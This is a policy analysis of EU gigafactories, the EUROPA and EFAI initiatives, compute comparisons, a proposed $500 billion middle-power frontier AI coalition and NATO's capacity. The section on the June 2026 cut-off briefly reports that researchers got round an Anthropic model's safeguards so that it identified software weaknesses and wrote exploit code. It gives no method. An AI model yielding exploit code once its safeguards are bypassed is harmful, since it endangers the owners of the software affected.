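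The AI factories serve many start-ups, smaller companies and researchers at the same time, which makes them a poor fit for a single very large training run. The gigafactories are supposed to fill that gap. The Commission announced four of them under InvestAI in 2025. Each would have about 100,000 chips, around four times as many as the AI factories then under construction, according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*. That implies about 25,000 chips per AI factory. By April 2026 the Commission had received 76 responses proposing 60 sites for gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

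On 30 July 2026, the Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the ceilings on EU funding used to calculate the totals in the last row.

| | Lot one | Lot two |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
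| EU money per project, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| EU money if every project gets the maximum | €2 billion | €3 billion |

The EU would provide at most €5 billion, and only €1 billion of that in the first phase. National governments would supply about the same amount, for a public total of up to €10 billion. The Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors, which would put the public share at no more than a third.

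Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and the 18 member states that had signed up by July will jointly buy computing time on them. The states will be large customers, but whoever trains a model on the machines will normally keep it, so the gigafactories don't make the EU a developer.

Bids were due by 12 November 2026. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027 and wants construction to begin that year. Each centre must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract, so a centre whose contract is signed in December 2027 could open as late as June 2029.

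The sites may also turn out smaller than the first plan suggested. The original budget was €5 billion per site. By November 2026 von der Leyen was speaking of seven sites and around €30 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That is about €4.3 billion per site. If each site still had 100,000 chips, about €43,000 per chip would have to pay for the chip and its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Projects in the first lot can get only half as much EU money as those in the second, so at least those sites will probably be smaller.

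### EUROPA

The EU has also offered computing time for a specific model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, announced a "European Frontier AI initiative" in October 2025 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). The initiative would include EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models. One of these, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, opened on 13 February 2026. Its single winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In return, the winner would train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, designed to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The Commission expected the model to be open.

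The 400 billion parameters are mostly weights, and they measure a model's size but not how much data the developer used or how capable the model is. The Commission also encouraged mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and so need much less computing power than their total size suggests. Meta had released an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024. By 2026 the size requirement was therefore fairly easy to meet, but outperforming the best systems was hard.

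On 19 June 2026, the European Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its open-source model will cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Virkkunen said that day that EUROPA shows Europe can match the best, but the timing makes this a statement of hope.

Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that the project can also use a separate cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips. This cluster is probably a larger resource than the EuroHPC time, which the article calls the real prize. EuroHPC would need more than 230,000 comparable chips for 2.5% of them to equal 5,760, and its biggest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of an older generation. The winner of the EU's flagship competition therefore seems likely to rely mainly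 on computers that the EU did not provide.

EUROPA is a grant of compute. The Commission set a minimum model size and an expectation of open release in advance, so it has influenced two decisions that a company would normally make alone. However, it has no continuing control, and once the weights are public, neither the Commission nor Domyn can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

### The European Future AI Initiative

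Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the Commission's support. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes EFAI as a non-profit laboratory for work that private investors consider too long-term and that universities lack the computing power and engineers to do. Luxembourg and the Netherlands were not among the 18 signatories of the gigafactory agreement in July, so the countries willing to take part vary from one programme to the next.

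EFAI will consist of two bodies, an EDIC and a laboratory. The member states are preparing the EDIC to pool their public computing capacity, and it will be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose the management and the first scientific priorities. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

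The founders say the resources for the first stage total more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have pledged €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. Libnanews notes that this sum includes computing time and engineering help, and that nobody has published how much cash the laboratory will receive.

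The public contribution is less certain. According to the Élysée text, the participating countries are "planning" to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour. Libnanews and the Polish newspaper Super Express's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describe the offer as still under study. The founders have not said which sites would supply the hours or how they would divide the burden. At an assumed rental price of €2 an hour, the offer would be worth €200 million a year, more than the private pledge. The largest part of EFAI's resources may therefore still be uncommitted.

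#### What it will work on

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models, but the official plan emphasizes research beyond today's large language models. The laboratory's early themes include new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific discovery, and models that predict how an action will change a physical scene. The founders hope the results will lead to new European companies.

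How much EFAI could contribute to transformative AI depends on whether the leading firms can get there by enlarging and improving the kind of model they already sell, which is disputed. If they can, EFAI is working on something else with far less money. If they need a new method, a small laboratory with good scientists could matter more than one would expect from its budget. Even then, it would have to turn its discovery into a working system before better-funded rivals copied it, and open science would make copying easy.

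EFAI is structured more like a coalition project in the strict sense than any other EU programme. The states would own the laboratory through the EDIC, but the laboratory's managers would choose the research. The founders have not yet settled the licences for results, models and weights, so it is unclear who could use a successful model and on what terms.

#### Whether it is the Franco-German initiative under a new name

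EFAI may have grown out of an earlier plan. On 17 July 2026 France and Germany agreed to structure an initiative called European Frontier AI, to strengthen Europe's computing, research, talent and investment, according to GZH's *Alemanha e França ampliam cooperação em defesa, minerais críticos e inteligência artificial* (2026). Both countries are among EFAI's founders, and the two initiatives have the same initials and are meant to pool much the same resources.

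This makes a change of name likely but does not prove it. The initials are weak evidence, because the Commission had used almost the same name since October 2025 for the programme that led to the Grand Challenge. In June 2026, the German institute DFKI and a French partner announced a Franco-German research centre with planned offices in Berlin, Saarbrücken and Paris. It appears to be a separate project, judging by Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026).

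### How much computing power this amounts to

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running without a break. Turning that into FLOP requires an assumption about speed. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Large training runs might achieve 40% of that maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The yearly total is then:

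100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. EFAI would need its entire allowance of computing time for about three and a half years to repeat that run.

The estimate depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a little more than twice as fast at the same precision, which would give about 9 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip. The table applies both speeds to the main European resources and compares each yearly total with the estimate for Grok 4. The yearly totals assume that the machines run all year and work on nothing else.

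| Resource | Number of chips | Yearly FLOP at the H100 speed | Yearly FLOP at the Blackwell speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI's proposed GPU-hours | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ (0.3 of Grok 4) | 3.2 × 10²⁶ (0.6 of Grok 4) |
| The separate cluster available to EUROPA | 5,760 | Not applicable | 1.6 × 10²⁶ (0.3 of Grok 4) |
| One gigafactory with 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (2.5 times Grok 4) | 2.8 × 10²⁷ (5.7 times Grok 4) |

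Some of these assumptions make the European projects look stronger than they are. A research laboratory uses much of its computing power on experiments and failed attempts, and EFAI will divide its hours among several teams. The hours may also come from different sites, and a large training run would need many of those chips together. Grok 4 was also more than a year old when EFAI was launched, so it is easier to match than current frontier models. However, the private partners will add their own computing time, and better training methods can reach the same performance with less compute.

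A full-size gigafactory with 100,000 chips could perform a run like Grok 4's in less than five months at the H100's speed, or in about two months at Blackwell speed. But it will also have to serve other customers, including those who only want to adapt or run existing models. Seven gigafactories, each with 100,000 Blackwell chips, would together have the speed of about 1.6 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

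### The argument over a "CERN for AI"

In 2025, von der Leyen described the gigafactory partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI". Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who co-founded the European AI network CLAIRE and have long campaigned for such an institution, object that the partnership is not a real CERN. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, also considers the European version watered down.

The critics have a good case that the gigafactories are unlike CERN. CERN is one laboratory with a common scientific programme, whereas the gigafactories will be several separate centres, funded mostly by private investors and used for separate projects. The European Commission's *EU launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* describes the EU's late-2025 pilot of a "virtual institute" for AI in science, which also pools resources without creating a central laboratory.

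The Commission defends shared machines by saying they will let all European scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models. This argument has some merit, because governments are poor at guessing which laboratory will succeed and open access allows many groups to try. But sharing leaves each group with little computing power. EuroHPC offered the winner of a competition for a frontier model at most one fortieth of its capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of outperforming the best systems in the world.

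The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues for a more ambitious version, in which a single European institution would build general-purpose AI that people can trust. EFAI is a step in that direction because it will have its own researchers and management, and member states will ultimately own it, though this addresses the objection about structure better than the one about scale.

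None of these programmes has AGI as its declared goal. The Grand Challenge comes nearest because it requires a general-purpose model that can adapt to many fields, but a system can do that and still fall far short of human experts. EFAI aims for scientific breakthroughs and new companies, and the nineteen-state project concentrates on industry. A customer could use the gigafactories to attempt AGI. The programmes are therefore limited evidence of Europe's potential, since a union that set out to build AGI might use its money and chips very differently.

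The EU could gain influence over a frontier developer more quickly by buying part of one. In June 2026 Virkkunen indicated that the EU was unlikely to take stakes in AI laboratories, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). By December the Commission was working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI, semiconductor and space companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). France's Mistral would be an obvious candidate, and it already plans to develop European computing capacity with ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. A minority stake would not by itself make the EU the developer, just as Amazon's investment in Anthropic does not make Amazon the developer of Anthropic's models. National leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and the Commission has promised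 to propose how to finance the wider effort.

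## Could a coalition without the United States reach the frontier?

The EU set up its AI programmes partly to depend less on American suppliers, and Canada, Japan and other middle powers also worry about this dependence. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using an American company's most capable models. One response was a costed plan for a frontier project without the United States.

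### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

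Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department used its export-control powers, which govern what goods and technology may go abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using these powers in this way, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

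The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards, and it had little to do with allies. The researchers got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do the same, including some from other companies. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but it also changed the safeguards and reports that the new version blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

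On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, nineteen days after the cut-off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on releases of Fable, Mythos and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Cyber Security News (2026), a trade site, adds that the department reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement.

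Besides imposing an export control on Anthropic, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

The practical damage to other countries was small. American customers lost access too, and everyone could fall back on older models. But when the government began to relent, it restored access to American organisations first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners. Anthropic and the US government settled the final terms between themselves. The episode is good evidence that Washington can cut off foreign users within hours, though it only weakly suggests that Washington wants to.

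### A plan for 500 billion dollars

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what it would take for other democracies to build a frontier system themselves. He published the essay within days of the cut-off, before anyone knew how briefly the cut-off would last. His argument rests on two assumptions. One is that no ally can rely on American frontier AI, because the US government acts quickly and mostly for domestic reasons. The other is that the best systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. If both are true, a country without a frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, and building its own is worth almost any sacrifice. Leicht has argued against both assumptions, but he thinks the evidence for them is growing.

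No middle power alone could pay for such a project or withstand American pressure. The founders would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but he doubts they would reliably join, since they need American security guarantees. Other states could pay for guaranteed access without getting full votes. The project would look much like an American AI laboratory, except that the member states' treasuries would provide most of the money and own most of the shares. It would absorb the useful teams from companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere without keeping their management or brands.

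| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep voters on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and state supercomputers, until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| Access to other companies' coding agents | 3 |
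| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht's items add up to roughly his $500 billion total, but some of the individual figures are doubtful. He sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to only $3–4.8 billion over four years. His electricity figure looks too low. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts, and running 5 gigawatts for a year takes about 44 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, one year's electricity would cost about $3 billion, which is what he allows for all four years. Neither error matters much, because chips and data centres make up more than half of the total.

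That largest item comes to $92,000–100,000 per chip, including the building around it. The EU's gigafactory plans budget about half as much per chip, if each site gets 100,000 chips. Leicht budgets more than the big American firms pay because the coalition would be new to building at this scale and would be buying in a crowded market. At the EU's price, the whole project would cost about $350 billion.

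Three million Blackwell chips are as fast as six to seven million H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is almost four times the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and about two fifths of what was running worldwide. Leicht based the three million figure on the computing power that one leading American laboratory has already scheduled. With few customers at first, the project would need fewer chips to serve them, but it would probably need more for research.

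#### Why another estimate is so much lower

Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They start from estimates for xAI's models in 2025, $480 million for a run and $3 billion for a cluster, and assume that these costs grow 2.4-fold and 1.9-fold a year, respectively. On these figures, a group of middle powers could afford to reach the frontier. However, Leicht's figure for chips and data centres is thirteen to fifteen times the projected cost of the 2028 cluster.

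The estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of one run and one cluster, and acknowledge that a leading laboratory may carry out several such projects a year. Leicht includes everything the project would use over four years, including experiments, further training after the main run, and the coding agents that would do much of the work. They also disagree about how far ingenuity can replace spending. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht answers that the well-known figures of a few million dollars for Chinese models cover only the final training run.

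Leicht's way of counting is better for a coalition that wants to stay at the frontier, because a single successful training run would keep it near the frontier for only a few months. His numbers are still guesses, and he says he is no expert on chips and data centres and might be "off by a lot".

#### Whether the money exists

The plan would cost about $125 billion a year, or around half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht compares it to Germany's special debt packages and considers the money technically simple but politically difficult to raise. By comparison, the American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were together expected to invest over $700 billion in 2026, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings.

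Brookings is less confident that raising the money would be even technically simple. All 27 governments must approve the EU's long-term budget and its sources of revenue, and revenue changes also need national ratification. Opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court, and the EU is due to begin repaying its pandemic debt in 2028. Brookings estimates that existing European and national instruments could plausibly provide tens of billions of dollars. Most of Leicht's $500 billion would therefore have to come from national budgets or from borrowing powers that the EU doesn't yet have.

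Leicht expects that, if all went well, a coalition would have a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first data centres opened, and a frontier model about two years after launch. He doesn't expect anyone to try. He offers the essay to supporters as a plan and to sceptics as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he would prefer middle powers to negotiate secure access to American models.

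### Chips, and what the coalition could withhold

Buying 3 million advanced chips would require American permission. Nvidia is an American company, the US government has the legal power to stop its exports, and Nvidia could easily find other buyers at home. Leicht thinks the administration is unlikely to restrict frontier models and then let allies buy the chips to make their own.

He sees two reasons why the US government might allow the chip sales. Nvidia has great influence in Washington and wants as many customers as possible. Chips also do no harm by themselves, so officials would worry about the sales only if they expected the project to succeed, and many would not. Their doubts would fade as the project made progress. Because the chips would arrive over four years, the government could still stop later deliveries once an early model impressed its intelligence agencies.

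Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield". If the US government cut off the coalition's chip supply, the coalition would withhold things that American chip companies need. The best known are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on a chip and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Others are raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. The coalition would ask only that the US let Nvidia keep selling to it. Nvidia would be among the first companies hurt by a shortage, so Leicht hopes it would argue the coalition's case in Washington.

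Britain's uranium set a precedent by leading American negotiators to resume negotiations in 1947. But using chips as leverage has several weaknesses, the most serious of which is the coalition's membership. Leicht expects South Korea, which makes most of the advanced memory, and Japan, which makes many of the special materials, to stay out. The EU, Canada and Australia would have ASML and its European suppliers, but much less of the rest of the supply chain.

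The timing also favours the United States. An American ban on chip sales would hurt the project at once, but chip factories in Taiwan could keep using the EUV machines they already own, at least until they needed parts and repairs. Those factories also make the chips that the coalition wants to buy, so cutting them off would damage the project too. And according to Brookings, American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, so Washington could claim authority over the machines the coalition meant to withhold.

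Brookings advises against using the supply chain as a threat at all, because doing so would provoke the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. It expects some American reaction even to a cautious project, such as licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors, or pressure through security ties. It suggests preparing for this by stockpiling chips, using software that can move between suppliers, and supporting other chipmakers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung. It concedes that none of these measures would close the gap in computing power.

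There may also be a diplomatic obstacle. The EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. A draft State Department letter that became public in August 2026 states that governments can't combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an organisation that China founded in July, but Brookings observes that the wording is broad enough to cover a project among allies. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

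On balance, the shield might work as a deterrent, because a chip war would badly hurt both sides and the coalition would be asking for little. But the shield could not make the project independent. A coalition without the United States would need the United States to tolerate it for at least its first four years.

### Researchers and coding agents

Leicht wants seven founders with the standing to start a frontier laboratory, about 150 senior researchers and about 3,000 other technical staff. He wants most of them to come from the leading American companies. Engineers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them, so hiring them would save the project from rediscovering what its rivals already know. Leicht calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. But those companies increasingly limit what each employee can see, so a recruit in 2028 may bring less knowledge than one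 in 2026.

The project would have to pay more in cash than American companies do, because it has no valuable shares to offer. It would also have to compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving those companies, which Leicht puts at $10 billion or more.

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful that researchers would come for the sake of the mission. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure doesn't show how many would move. The count includes a Canadian or a German who has spent a whole career in California, and it ranks researchers by citations, not by experience in training very large models.

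Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta as a company that had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Leicht still counted it among the struggling companies in June 2026, but by late November its models were in the top ten on Arena. A rich company that has fallen behind can apparently recover, though Meta needs nobody's permission to buy chips and can pay for them from its own profits.

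AI agents that write and run code now do a large share of the work in a leading laboratory. A new project would have to rent these agents from its competitors until it could build its own. According to Leicht, Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and others may follow. He would offer a competitor such as OpenAI a generous contract, possibly with the agents running on the coalition's own chips, and he budgets $3 billion for the first eighteen months.

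If no company sold the project access to its agents, the project could fall back on open-weight models, which are weaker. How much this would slow the project down depends on how much the best agents speed up research, which outsiders can't easily measure. If the effect is large, the companies with the best agents will pull further ahead each month, and a late start will be very hard to make up.

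### Keeping the members and the voters

The United States could undermine the coalition by offering just one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht thinks Britain would be the most likely member to receive such an offer, and that it might prefer to negotiate with Washington from the start. Members can also lose interest without an American offer, as Britain did with the Europa rocket and Airbus.

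His remedy is to make governments irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the beginning. A government that left would also lose its shares in the laboratory. But shares in a laboratory without a competitive model are worth little, so the penalty for leaving would be smallest in the first two years, when the project is most fragile.

The Brookings proposal would give members an earlier stake in the coalition. Each government would open its public contracts to other members' companies, and only members that kept contributing would get subsidised computing power and access to the shared models. Members could still make deals with American or Chinese firms, as long as these did not divert shared assets or weaken the coalition's security. That freedom would make joining easier, but also give Washington an obvious way to draw a member out gradually.

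Leicht calls voters the biggest uncertainty in the plan. The project would spend enormous sums for about two years before it had a frontier model, while AI was probably becoming less popular. The $80 billion would go on limiting household electricity bills, subsidising power for industry, and paying both the regions that host data centres and the people the project harms. He describes this spending as, in effect, a package of bribes, though a defensible one.

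He also thinks the project would be more popular than its American rivals, because it would not have to sell addictive products or replace workers quickly to make a profit. This is plausible for the first few years, but much less so if the project builds AGI, which would threaten the same jobs whoever owned it.

The coalition would have to keep spending after it reached the frontier. Leicht expects a new model to stay there for about three months. American companies finance the next model with revenue from a huge market, which the coalition would lack at first. Governments would be the main customers, and he suggests that members might have to push their companies to use the project's models even where American ones were available. If the project's models were worse, using them would make the companies less productive.

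### Cheaper designs

Other proposals for cooperation among middle powers require less money or carry less political risk. They also have different goals, and for most of them being first hardly matters.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What it would do first | How much the frontier matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's project | EU, Canada and Australia, with others invited | Build data centres and recruit a laboratory | Essential |
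| Abecassis and colleagues' Blueprint | Middle powers, with no fixed list | Pool existing computing power and researchers | The aim, but falling short would still bring benefits |
| Airbus for AI | Ten named countries and others, starting with a few laboratories | Offer a shared service based on existing open models | A later goal |
| Brookings' regulated uses | Japan, South Korea and Europe | Supply AI for infrastructure, health care and defence | Not needed |
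| Project Tapestry | Research bodies and companies | Train open models across several sites | A later goal |

#### The Oxford Blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, several of them at Oxford, come closest to Leicht's ambition. They want the partnership to reach the frontier and then keep up with it or even overtake it, but they don't think it must match American spending or take the lead to be worthwhile. Even a partnership that fell short would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and strengthen its members' position in negotiations over AI rules.

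They would concentrate on unusually reliable general models, expecting banks, hospitals and governments to pay for reliability. They would also fund many small research projects in case making models larger stops yielding worthwhile gains. Leicht thinks the search for a new method is unlikely to succeed, and he suspects that if one exists, a company with more chips will find it first.

The November 2025 memo relied on five gigafactories opening by 2027, but the EU now expects to choose the winning bids in early 2027. The memo also assumes that American companies will keep selling chips to the partnership, and it includes no plan in case they stop.

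#### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Public AI Company made up of existing national laboratories and firms, such as Mistral, Cohere, Spain's supercomputing centre and Japan's RIKEN institute. The company would carry out the expensive first stage of training once for all the partners. Each national partner would then adapt the resulting model to its own language and laws and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines fly the same aircraft.

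Tan and colleagues think the main problem is that publicly funded models find few users. Even Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the French market in July 2025. So the company would first build demand for existing open models and put off training a $2 billion model of its own. They think ten people could produce a first version in three months with 100,000 GPU-hours, for about $150,000. The European Future AI Initiative hopes for a thousand times as many GPU-hours every year.

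Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) describes the team behind the idea as "actively incubating" it. Starting small and planning for an orderly shutdown if the company fails to grow are both sensible precautions. But a prototype of that size would test only whether the partners can work together and attract users, not whether they could train a frontier model.

#### Regulated uses

Brookings recommends that such a coalition give up the race for the best general model and supply AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, ports, telecommunications and defence, where buyers care who operates a system and under whose law. American companies are less established in factories and robotics than in office software. China is very strong in factories and robotics, and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, but many governments would not allow a Chinese controller into a power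 station, however cheap it was.

The starting point would be Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and hopes to have a model around fiscal year 2030. Governments would support the effort mainly as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so even a small share of that, promised in advance, would exceed the gigafactory budget.

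Brookings estimates that a regulated-use programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which could approach Leicht's total. But it can be built in stages that each produce something useful, while most of the money in Leicht's plan would be spent before anybody knew whether the project had worked.

#### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April. Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of machine learning, is its chief science adviser. The participants use federated training. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and then exchanges weights with the others, so all the copies improve without any data leaving its site. Countries that refuse to export their health records or industrial data could still contribute to a common model.

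On 1 September the organisers announced their first result, that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models this way, according to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026). They presented it as an early step and also published the findings that disappointed them. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the participants plan to start from an existing open-weight model and train their own base model only once they have enough computing power and experience.

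The result supports the claim that organisations in different countries can train models together while keeping their data at home, but not yet that they could do so at the frontier, where slow connections between countries would be a much bigger handicap. Abecassis and colleagues also favour linking data centres across borders for some of the training, but they expect concentrated computing power to keep an advantage. Linking sites would help a coalition make better use of its members' chips, but it wouldn't add any, and the members would still have far fewer than the leading companies.

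Tapestry is also a project of organisations, with no treaty or joint government budget, and one of its first four sites was in Virginia. It is therefore useful to a coalition of states mainly as a source of methods.

### Whether a fast follower is worth having

A fast follower is a developer that stays a steady few months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that becoming one is almost never worth a large public project, although it looks like the natural compromise to many governments because following costs much less than leading. If the United States withholds its best systems and those systems decide economic and military contests, a follower's weaker model won't help. If the United States keeps selling access, middle powers can buy the better model.

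He adds that following would become harder just when countries needed it most. Followers learn a great deal by using the leading models, and some use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Neither is possible with a model that only the US government and its chosen partners can use.

Abecassis and colleagues also reject a strategy of following the leaders, mainly because of its cost. Leaders can spend the money they earn from their lead on the next model, while a follower needs subsidies every year and its customers work with inferior tools. They also expect security agencies to block the release of model weights once the models become dangerous enough. They are less clear about the size of the current lag, giving three months for some abilities in one passage and more than six months for open models in another.

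The best reply to Leicht is that access need not be permanently open or permanently closed. In June 2026, access to two models was cut off for nineteen days, then restored on terms that the US government may be able to change. A country that expects more such interruptions could use a second-best model as a backup, much as a hospital keeps a generator. During a cut-off, the follower's model should be compared with whatever else is available that day, and for most work in a hospital, a tax office or a factory, a model that is six months old will do. The country would have to start before an emergency, because data centres and research teams take years to build. A credible alternative would also strengthen its position when it negotiates prices and terms with American suppliers.

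Leicht agrees that followers weaken American leverage somewhat and are useful for secure applications and private data, and he would encourage them through ordinary economic policy. But he objects to making one the goal of a large multinational project.

He has a good argument on that narrower point, because a government can get much of the insurance more cheaply. It can download an open-weight model, run it on its own chips and keep it whatever Washington decides. Brookings recommends this as a fallback. A publicly funded follower would have to offer something beyond the best free model. It might do so if open releases stopped, if the best ones were Chinese and a government did not trust them, or if their licences ruled out military use. Each of these is possible, and together they probably justify keeping a capable team and some secure data centres, but they don't justify spending anything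 near $500 billion.

As insurance, a follower also has a limit that no amount of spending would remove. It could keep public services running through a nineteen-day interruption, but it would help much less against a state whose newest system could break into those services' computers. Leicht designed his project to meet that kind of danger.

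## Could NATO be the developer?

A frontier project inside NATO would avoid the main weakness of a middle-power coalition, because it would include the United States and its AI companies. NATO also has secure networks and rules for handling secrets that a new coalition would have to create. But the organisation itself is small. Most of the soldiers, weapons and money that people associate with NATO belong to its 32 member states.

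### What NATO can decide and pay for

Every NATO decision needs the consent of all the members. According to NATO, its committees never vote, from the North Atlantic Council, where the members' ambassadors meet, down to the most junior body. The founding treaty does not mention this rule (Traugutt, *Is Consensus Still Necessary Within NATO?*, 2016), but members have followed it since 1949. In July 2026 Turkey tried at the last minute to hold up a €27 billion plan to modernise military fuel pipelines and storage, and the plan went through only after Turkey relented (Jack, *NATO seals €27B overhaul of Cold War-era fuel network*, 2026).

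Members have found ways to soften the consensus rule. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody formally objects. In the 1980s a few dissenters sometimes let a decision through and recorded their reservations in footnotes. NATO also moved some military decisions to committees on which France did not sit, as it did in February 2003 after France, Germany and Belgium had blocked plans to protect Turkey before the Iraq war. These methods work when a government is merely reluctant, but one that thought a powerful AI system threatened its own security would object openly.

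NATO's common budget is also small compared with the cost of frontier AI. For 2026 the members agreed a military budget of €2.42 billion and a civil budget of €528.2 million, according to NATO (2025). With the programme that pays for shared infrastructure, the total came to €5.3 billion. The ceiling for 2027 is €6.5 billion, according to NATO (2026), and most of that will go on headquarters, exercises, communications and construction. Even if NATO stopped all of those and spent the full €6.5 billion on AI, it would cover little more than a third of the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading computing cluster in 2028.

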